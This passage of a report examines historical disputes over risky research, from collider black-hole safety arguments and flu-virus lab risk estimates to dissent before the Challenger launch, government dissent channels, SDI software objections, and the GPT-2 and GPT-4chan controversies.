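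Survival is also problematic as evidence because observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have not, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. They tried to get around this by using the date of Earth's formation, reasoning that if catastrophes were common, most civilizations would have arisen earlier than ours. Their upper limit on the risk from accelerators was one in a trillion a year.

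In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that their argument contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last four billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date gives no information about that rate. The original reasoning works better for a collapse of empty space, which could destroy a region before any planets formed there. Ord and colleagues had offered Tegmark and Bostrom's work as an example of physicists finding and fixing a flaw, but that fix was itself disputed.

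### The Large Hadron Collider

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008, was that it might make a black hole. Johnson (2017) traces how physicists' reassurances changed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists found that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Then a respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation, which no experiment had confirmed, and CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on that theory.

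The new safety group compared the LHC with cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programs on Earth and about 10³¹ in the visible universe. But any black hole produced by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and, if uncharged, might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay.

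Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. Neutron stars are denser, but their magnetic fields can reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they reach the surface. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they concluded that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be very old. A slower one would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime.

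In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Plaga described black holes with different properties, which might give off dangerous radiation without leaving any trace in the stars. Giddings and Mangano argued in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that his scenario was inconsistent. Johnson says they answered only some of Plaga's points, days before the collider was due to start.

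Johnson thinks the reviewers' changing reasons for the same conclusion could indicate that they wanted a particular result. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and one of the four, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion." Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always gave the same answer, but his remark is unlikely to reassure a skeptic. Johnson also notes that a magnet built for the LHC burst during a test in 2007 because of a simple imbalance of forces that four engineering reviews had missed.

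Ord and colleagues recommend adding new arguments. A black hole could threaten the Earth only if two safety arguments both failed, one based on evaporation and the other on the survival of white dwarfs. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the two were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be one in ten thousand. Ord and colleagues praised this use of multiple arguments but did not think it was enough. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, a one in ten thousand chance of both being wrong would be acceptable only if the risk of disaster in that case was below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, though a particle physicist might reply that nobody had justified a higher one either.

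### Giving the virus to mice

The biologists' fear was easier to test. They worried that *E. coli* carrying the genes of a tumor virus might get into someone's gut and pass on the virus. To test this risk, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, and worked in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland. A local resident sued to stop the experiment, but a federal judge turned him down in 1978.

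The researchers first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate millionths of a gram of the DNA did not become infected.

For the main experiment, the researchers put polyoma DNA into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria, and used these to carry it into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then tested the animals' blood for antibodies to polyoma. None of these mice became infected. Purified plasmid DNA with a single copy of the viral genes did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral part free. But some mice did become infected when injected with material carrying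 two copies joined end to end, probably because a cell can turn such a pair back into a complete viral genome.

The NIH team concluded that putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli* made it far safer than the virus itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the infections from paired copies showed a possible new route for a virus to spread, and that the experiments had not covered all the risks. Both sides had a point. Polyoma was a severe test of one hazard, since a tiny dose of the virus infects a mouse, but the experiments gave no information about bacteria that make toxins or about hardier strains.

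The number of animals also limits what any such trial can show. If none of 100 animals becomes infected, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Large doses help, because each animal then represents many smaller exposures. Even so, the mouse experiments could not have established a risk as low as one in a billion. Their finding that the feared mechanism worked badly was more useful to people writing laboratory rules.

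### Two estimates for the same kind of laboratory

A full trial of enhanced flu viruses would mean infecting people. In the journal *mBio* in 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, instead estimated the risk from accident records. American high-security laboratories had reported four infections in a little over 2,000 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory each year. Earlier models suggested that between 5% and 60% of infections with a transmissible flu virus would start a wide outbreak. Multiplying the two figures gave a yearly chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic might kill between two million and 1.4 billion people, and put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

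Ron Fouchier answered in the same journal in 2015 that his research would cause such an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the yearly probability is over three million times smaller than their lowest estimate.

That gap comes from the chance that a worker catches the virus and the chance that the worker passes it on, not from the death toll. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of infections at many laboratories. Fouchier objected that the recorded infections did not involve viruses, and argued that his laboratory's sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine plans lowered the risk. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would necessarily spread well among people.

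If seven precautions each cut a risk tenfold and fail independently, together they cut it ten-million-fold. But a single mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014, the CDC accidentally shipped H5N1 in a flu sample that was supposed to contain a much milder strain, so the recipients had no reason to take the precautions that H5N1 requires.

Under the flawed-argument formula, even a small chance of error raises Fouchier's estimate sharply. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning is unsound, and that if it is, the risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in ten thousand. The total is then about one in ten million a year, some 3,000 times his estimate but a thousand times below theirs. Anyone who thinks his reasoning is more likely wrong than right will get a result close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Gryphon Scientific, the company that assessed the risks for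 the American government, mostly compared experiments with one another instead of giving absolute probabilities, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

### How the warnings turned out

None of these four warnings has come true. The atmosphere cannot burn, and the living bacteria did not give mice polyoma. RHIC ran for about 25 years and the LHC is still running, with no sign of a strangelet or a black hole. That is good evidence against a quick disaster from those machines, subject to Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors. Other warnings in this history did come true, such as Leo Szilard's warning about the bomb and the Franck committee's warning about an arms race, but those were predictions of what governments would do on purpose.

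The flu estimates remain untested. Suppose ten laboratories did such work for 15 years, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, which is Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate. The chance of no pandemic would be about 86%. It would be almost 100% under Fouchier's figures, so 15 years without a pandemic would favor his estimate only slightly. That outcome would be the most likely one even if the expected death toll were tens of thousands a year, so it can't show that the warning was unreasonable.

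Kent objected that physicists had called a limit of one in ten thousand comfortable. He never predicted that the collider would destroy the Earth, and its safe operation does not make "comfortable" a more sensible description of that limit.

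## Why do doubters stay silent, and do official dissent channels help?

Adrian Kent did not work at Brookhaven, so he could criticize its safety review without angering a boss or close colleagues. Most internal dissenters have to worry about both. Psychologists and management researchers have studied why they keep quiet, and several American government agencies have set up official channels to encourage them to speak.

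### Disagreeing with a whole room

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment on what people do when everyone around them disagrees with them. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated each student with six to eight other young men and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

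A single opponent hardly affected the students, while three produced nearly the full effect. An ally mattered far more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the right answer, the students' errors fell to a quarter of their earlier rate. Their errors fell to 9% even when the other dissenter chose a line that was more obviously wrong than the majority's.

Asch also tried taking the ally away. With an ally for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. If the ally then joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as if they had never had one. Errors rose less if he instead made an excuse and left the room.

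In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the basic experiment with 210 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25%. On one of their political questions, 72% of the students supported more power for trade unions when the rest of the group did, compared with 29% when the group opposed it.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present findings like Asch's, points out that about two-thirds of the crucial answers in his study were independent, although people often tell his results as a story about human weakness. The students were among strangers, with almost nothing at stake. An engineer might find it easier to contradict colleagues who respect her, or harder because she has to work with them the next day.

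Asch's line-comparison task had an obvious right answer, but disputes about risk usually don't. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 experiment with 90 participants in which rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. People who really want to be right may rely on the group when they can't tell for themselves. Deferring is not always foolish. Some of Asch's students sincerely concluded that they must be mistaken, and Bostrom and colleagues advise a lone actor to take other people's judgment into account. But if every doubter defers silently, nobody learns how many doubters there were.

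### Can a manager appoint a dissenter?

Since one dissenter makes it easier for others to disagree, a manager might assign someone to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as someone who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were all written by the experimenters. Two of the supposed people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third, person B, argued for a high award and was presented either as believing in it or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. B's arguments were the same in both versions. The participants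 then listed their thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) counted and graded the solutions that participants proposed, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate. People can easily treat an assigned argument as an exercise, and since the speaker's words had not changed in the earlier experiment, the difference must have come from what people thought of the speaker.

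Appointed critics may still be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocates with dialectic inquiry, another formal way of introducing disagreement. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. The study did not include sincere dissenters, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth, whose results suggest that a manager would gain more by hearing from people who already have doubts.

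### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often kept quiet about a colleague's or superior's poor performance, and nearly as often about problems in how the organization worked. A man at a nonprofit said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

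Employees who stayed silent most often said they feared that speaking up would give them a bad name and so damage relationships they valued. Some feared for their jobs. When one man raised a concern about company policies, his superiors told him to shut up and said he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, so he became what he called a "yes man." The third most common reason, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015), was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

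The 85% figure doesn't measure how often people stay silent. The researchers recruited volunteers from part-time MBA classes for what they described as a study about speaking up, and almost anyone who has worked for a few years could probably remember staying silent once. Other evidence points the same way, though. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers, that linked silence to a feeling of having little power. In a magazine survey of 845 line managers, described in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

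Fear of a bad reputation and a sense of futility need different remedies. A rule against retaliation might help protect doubters from dismissal or demotion, but it can't make colleagues like someone who delays their project. It also doesn't give doubters a reason to think managers will listen.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because the forecast was for freezing weather. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster, and cold rubber stiffens, so the rings might not seal a joint fast enough to hold back the hot gas. After the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found a lot of soot where gas had blown past a seal, and the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature.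 Six months before *Challenger*'s launch, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's managers in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew.

NASA's managers objected during the conference call. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster program, noted that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA official, said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

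Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until it was clear that nobody was listening. The senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and none of the engineers in Utah spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the approval and continued to object. The next morning a joint leaked, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

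NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that this one was unsafe. They could not do that, partly because they had concentrated on the flights with damage. Nobody on the call presented a comparison of all the flights by temperature. The commission later made one and found damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300, because only 35 of the 10,626 possible groups of four flights come entirely from those seven.

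The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought this too simple, and argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed NASA's rules. Damage to the seals, which the designers had not expected, first appeared in 1981. Engineers and managers at both organizations studied it, decided that the risk was acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those decisions, so when they objected the night before the launch, they were contradicting their own earlier judgments with evidence that looked weak by NASA's usual standards.

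Vaughan's account explains why conscientious people had been flying with damaged seals for years, which the simpler account does not. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 supports her account. Insulating foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and when it struck *Columbia*'s wing at launch, managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. But her account does not excuse the private meeting in which four managers overrode the people who understood the seals. The commission's complaint about customer pressure fits that meeting better.

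The engineers' final silence also wasn't much like that of Asch's students, because the engineers had already argued for hours and lost. Their silence still did harm, because it let people elsewhere on the call think that they had changed their minds. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute. After McDonald testified about it, Thiokol took away much of his authority and restored it only under pressure from Congress.

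### Three official channels

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed the American government's dissent channels in 2020. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* distinguishes channels that only pass an objection to senior officials from those that require someone to reach a conclusion about it. The State Department has the first kind, while NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, have the second.

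| | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA dissenting opinion | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident | After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 | 1971, during the Vietnam War |
| Who may file | Employees and contractors | Staff who think a decision is against NASA's interests | US citizens whom the department employs directly |
| Who decides | A senior manager, after a panel reports | The responsible manager, with appeals up to the head of NASA | Nobody has to; the secretary of state's policy planning staff replies |
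| Protection | Rule against reprisal; filers can stay anonymous by using a stand-in | Rule against retaliation, with no stated penalties | Rule against retaliation; the inspector general may investigate |
| Use | About three a year from 2010 to 2018 | No central count | Usually five to ten a year |
| Does filing hold up the decision? | Not automatically | Usually | No |

None of the three agencies publishes the share of objections that change a decision. The number of cases is also weak evidence of whether the channels work, because few filings could mean that employees are afraid or that they settle most disputes by talking to their supervisors. Harrison's internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), made this point and added that the agency would keep its channels even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer.

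### The nuclear regulator

The NRC's panel normally has at least three members, from outside the chain of command if possible, and one is supposed to come from a list the objector supplies. An employee who loses can appeal, usually to the agency's top career official. Under the NRC's (2023) rules, senior officials should also act on an objection that seems urgent for public safety. A separate process, called non-concurrence, covers draft positions. Staff used it about 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018.

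POGO found that it was not uncommon for dissents to lead to changes or clarifications of policy. In 2019, for example, the agency rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, then changed several procedures after he appealed.

The objectors themselves were less satisfied. In a 2016 survey, everyone who answered said that filing a differing professional opinion had harmed them, for instance through lost assignments or exclusion from meetings. In 2013, three-quarters of the respondents who had used non-concurrence said it had led to a worse performance rating. Both groups were small and reported what they believed, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The agency's own study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisal, but concluded that the belief in it could keep employees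 quiet. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, interpreted the same study more harshly. The NRC (2014) reported that 15% of staff in general would be unwilling to use the process. The agency found this figure encouraging, but those 15% might include people with important concerns.

The process has also been slow. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the agency let the owner run the reactor for up to 62 days with only one emergency generator available. Staff members filed formal objections to the approval, as Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC’s Decision Making*. Most reviews of such objections between 2005 and 2013 had taken 200 to 300 days, so at that pace the 62 days would have ended long before anyone ruled on them.

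In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a target of 11 to 21 business days for reviewing a differing professional opinion. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff assigned to a case will work only on that case, and that a screening tool will rank objections by importance to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended matching the effort to the safety stakes. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said that many of the disputes were not very significant for safety and that nobody wanted to spend years on them.

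A quick answer would have been more useful in a case like Palo Verde, but the screening is riskier. Someone who thinks the agency has underestimated a danger is disputing its view of what matters for safety, and the agency will now use that same view to screen the objection before the review starts.

### The diplomats

A message sent through the State Department's dissent channel bypasses supervisors, and the sender usually gets a reply within 60 days, though it may only restate existing policy. The department created the channel partly to stop leaks. William Macomber, a senior official at the time, said the right to dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house."

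The channel has had some successes. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used it to complain that overlapping offices were hampering American policy in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the department's leaders reconsidered the arrangement. Joseph Cassidy had a more typical experience. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, he wrote a memo challenging the American embassy's political strategy there. He learned much later that officials had seen merit in the memo, but not enough to stop a strategy already under way.

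The rule against retaliation has not always worked. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, punished two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose her. The inspector general upheld their complaint, and the secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban on several mostly Muslim countries. After the message leaked, his press secretary said the signers should "get with the program or they can go."

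Diplomats also used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the administration closed the agency. A State Department rule still exempts dissent messages from the review required for employees' public statements. New employees may not know this, because their orientation no longer mentions the channel, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which cites *The New York Times*.

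### Could a channel have stopped the launch?

An objection from the contractor, Thiokol, could have stopped the Challenger launch in 1986, because NASA's George Hardy would not overrule it. But only Thiokol's managers could object on the company's behalf, and they withdrew their objection without their engineers' consent.

Under NASA's present procedure, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the case for each position, or argue in person if there is no time to write. The decision is usually delayed, but a manager can go ahead if they acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. At least two disputes have reached the head of the agency. One NASA safety manager said that two cases he helped with took between four and seven months.

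This would have fixed some of what went wrong before *Challenger*. An appeal could have brought the dispute to the officials who never heard about it, and making the launch wait would have put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to fly. But the managers would still have made the decision. Mulloy thought the engineers' evidence was weak, and he might have been willing to accept the risk in writing. NASA lets managers do this so that a minor complaint can't halt a whole program. That is reasonable, since most objections to a launch will not be as good as Boisjoly's.

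An anonymous channel would have been less useful that night. NASA set one up in 1987, 16 years before *Columbia* was lost, and by 2020 employees and contractors had used it at least 808 times, or about 25 times a year. They mail their reports to a contractor, who removes anything that might identify them. NASA said in 2014 that it usually took nine to 18 months to close a case that wasn't critical.

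## How have computer scientists disputed what should be built or published?

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In 1985 its office put David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, on a panel to study the computers that would run a missile defense, at $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on June 28. He objected to a system that nobody could test before the country needed it. Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, had soot from earlier flights as evidence before the *Challenger* launch.

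Parnas was not a pacifist. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that Parnas had helped develop software for a navy fighter-bomber and still consulted for the navy.

### Software that nobody could test

Parnas sent eight essays with his resignation letter and published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He first explained why software fails more often than other engineering products. In most machines, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behavior, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. But a small change in a program's input can send it down a different path, and a large program has too many paths for anyone to check. Programmers make such software reliable by using it and fixing what breaks, and Parnas recalled debugging notes written on the walls of trucks that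 had carried computers in Vietnam.

He thought this was impossible for missile defense for several reasons. The designers would not know what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the Soviets could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could stage a realistic test. The war might last only half an hour, leaving no time for repairs. Even if the software happened to work, the country could never trust it enough to give up its own missiles.

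Parnas also doubted that mathematical proof could replace testing. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. Later, in 2009, an Australian team proved that an operating system's core of about 8,700 lines was correct. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a defense against an attack that the enemy would design.

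### The panel members who stayed

The SDI office conceded that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but said it had hired Parnas and the others to find better ones. In December, his former colleagues on the panel published their answer, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which thanks Parnas for his help. They agreed that software was the program's hardest problem, but concluded that adequate software was possible with technology that could be ready within several years. They proposed redesigning the whole defense so that its parts depended less on one another. Engineers could then test a few parts and infer how the full system would perform.

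Richard Lipton, a panel member who had once been Parnas's student, defended this idea at a Stanford debate that month. According to a critic of SDI who took notes for the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an email newsletter, Lipton accepted many of Parnas's criticisms of the earlier, centralized design. He proposed separate armed satellites, each with its own sensors and computers and perhaps its own software supplier, and joked that the KGB could write the software for one of them.

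Parnas replied that a set of satellites is still a system, and that the satellites would have to share information to do such a difficult job. He also questioned the assumption that successive layers of defense would fail independently. If each of three layers stops 90% of the warheads that reach it and the failures are independent, one warhead in a thousand gets through, or nine of the roughly 9,000 the Soviets had. If the same error lets the same tenth past every layer, 900 get through.

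At a Senate hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the proposed missile defense to the telephone network, which worked well although its parts often failed. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas rejected the comparison because people used the telephone network constantly and no enemy was trying to make it fail.

Bowyer (2002), who turned a similar debate at MIT into teaching material in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, thought Parnas had won on the narrow question. Parnas had said that nobody could test the system, and his opponent, Charles Seitz, had mostly answered that engineers could build it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also came close to Parnas's view. Its report *SDI* (1988), whose advisory panel included both men, warned of a significant probability that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used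 in war. SDI officials answered that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

Defenders of SDI argued more convincingly that a defense did not have to be trustworthy to be useful. If it might stop many warheads, Soviet planners could not count on a successful first strike. Parnas thought this uncertainty would backfire, because the Americans would not trust the defense and would keep their missiles, while the Soviets would have to assume it worked and would build more. Programming experience could not settle this disagreement, which depended on how governments would behave. Cohen and Seitz (1986) said in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy had not been the panel's job.

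The government ended SDI in 1993 without building the defense Reagan had described, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

### Refusing the money

Parnas was more troubled by several colleagues who told him they agreed the software was impossible but wanted to continue because the program might pay for some good research. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said old friends had written to him suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He considered this a fraud on the public, though his friends could have answered that governments often pay for useful science for bad reasons.

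In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started separate petitions, later merged, against taking money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds," according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. They argued that each respected university on the list of contractors would make the program look more credible to Congress. Unlike the biologists who agreed in 1974 to put off certain experiments, whoever paid for them, the SDI signers could still do the same research if they found another sponsor.

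By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included majorities in 59 physics departments. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories wrote to Congress instead, because many of them could not choose who funded their work and signing a pledge might have meant promising to resign. About 90 scientists joined a group that supported SDI.

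The pledge went further than most physicists wanted. A group opposed to SDI paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, in which 54% called the program a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favored basic laboratory research on missile defense. Jack Ruina, who was deeply worried about SDI, argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that scientists should be very cautious about pressing colleagues to turn down money.

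Opponents of the program had some reason to fear losing their grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims," even for basic research. Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts at once and was surprised to keep them.

When some scientists pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), there were always others to take it. At Cornell, where one of the petitions began, the director of the electrical engineering department told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of its faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* later described a Cornell engineer using SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. The pledge still made it hard for the Reagan administration to claim that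 scientists were united behind the program.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Parnas did not want anyone to build the missile defense, but OpenAI had already built GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019, and researchers argued about who else should have it. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

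Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its results. Academics also needed a copy of the model to study its biases or learn to detect text it had generated. Anyone who shared OpenAI's fears could complain instead that the company had described its method well enough for others to repeat it.

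Others tried to reproduce GPT-2 within months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version, then changed his mind after talking with OpenAI employees. He still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, but he decided that researchers should get used to holding models back before a dangerous one appeared. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University graduates, released a copy that had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Frédéric Joliot had reasoned similarly when he published his neutron results in 1939.

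When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The fears about GPT-2 now look overdone, but OpenAI could not have known that in February. The nine-month delay hindered other researchers fairly little and gave outsiders time to look for problems before the full release.

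### Impact statements and ethics reviewers

In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, told all authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Some researchers welcomed the rule. Others said that nobody could predict the social effects of a theorem, or that authors would use the statements to advertise their papers. During a Twitter argument about the rule, someone asked when a researcher should ever drop a paper because of its impact. Joseph Redmon, who had created a popular program for recognizing objects in images, answered that he had quit computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy.

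Reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement, but they could refer it to ethics specialists. In 2020 the specialists reviewed 13 papers out of more than 9,000, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. The next year the organizers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks authors, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harms. They also made it easier for reviewers to flag papers. In 2023 they added a code of ethics.

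| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |

These figures come from NeurIPS (2021) and NeurIPS (2023). A flag means only that a reviewer wanted another look. In 2022, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers from the conference's datasets track, according to NeurIPS (2022). Many of the concerns there involved privacy or the consent of people whose data researchers had collected.

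Few of the flags have much to do with dangerous research as this report uses the term. In the main part of the 2023 conference, reviewers flagged 122 papers over discrimination or bias, 91 over privacy and security, and 76 (about 0.6% of submissions) for inappropriate applications or impact.

Hyland and Moss (2026), who chair NeurIPS's ethics reviews, explain in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* that the conference does not publicly label flagged papers. Authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names, and if their paper is accepted, they can choose whether to publish the reviews. This protects authors from unfair accusations and reviewers from angry colleagues, but it also means that outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer objected to or whether the authors changed anything.

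The NeurIPS organizers can be strict when a rule is easy to apply. In June 2026 they announced that they would reject 178 opinion papers, 18.4% of those submitted, for breaking the conference's policy on writing with AI (NeurIPS, 2026). Other conferences have kept or revived written statements on ethics or impact. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires every author to discuss ethics. ICML, another large machine learning conference, brought back impact statements in 2024, but it offers authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here."

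Conference reviewers usually see research after the authors have finished it, and often after they have posted it online. They have even less influence over companies, which can release a model without submitting a paper.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is full of racist abuse. He then let bots post thousands of the model's messages on the board without telling users they were talking to a machine. He also put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site's managers first restricted access to it and then blocked downloads.

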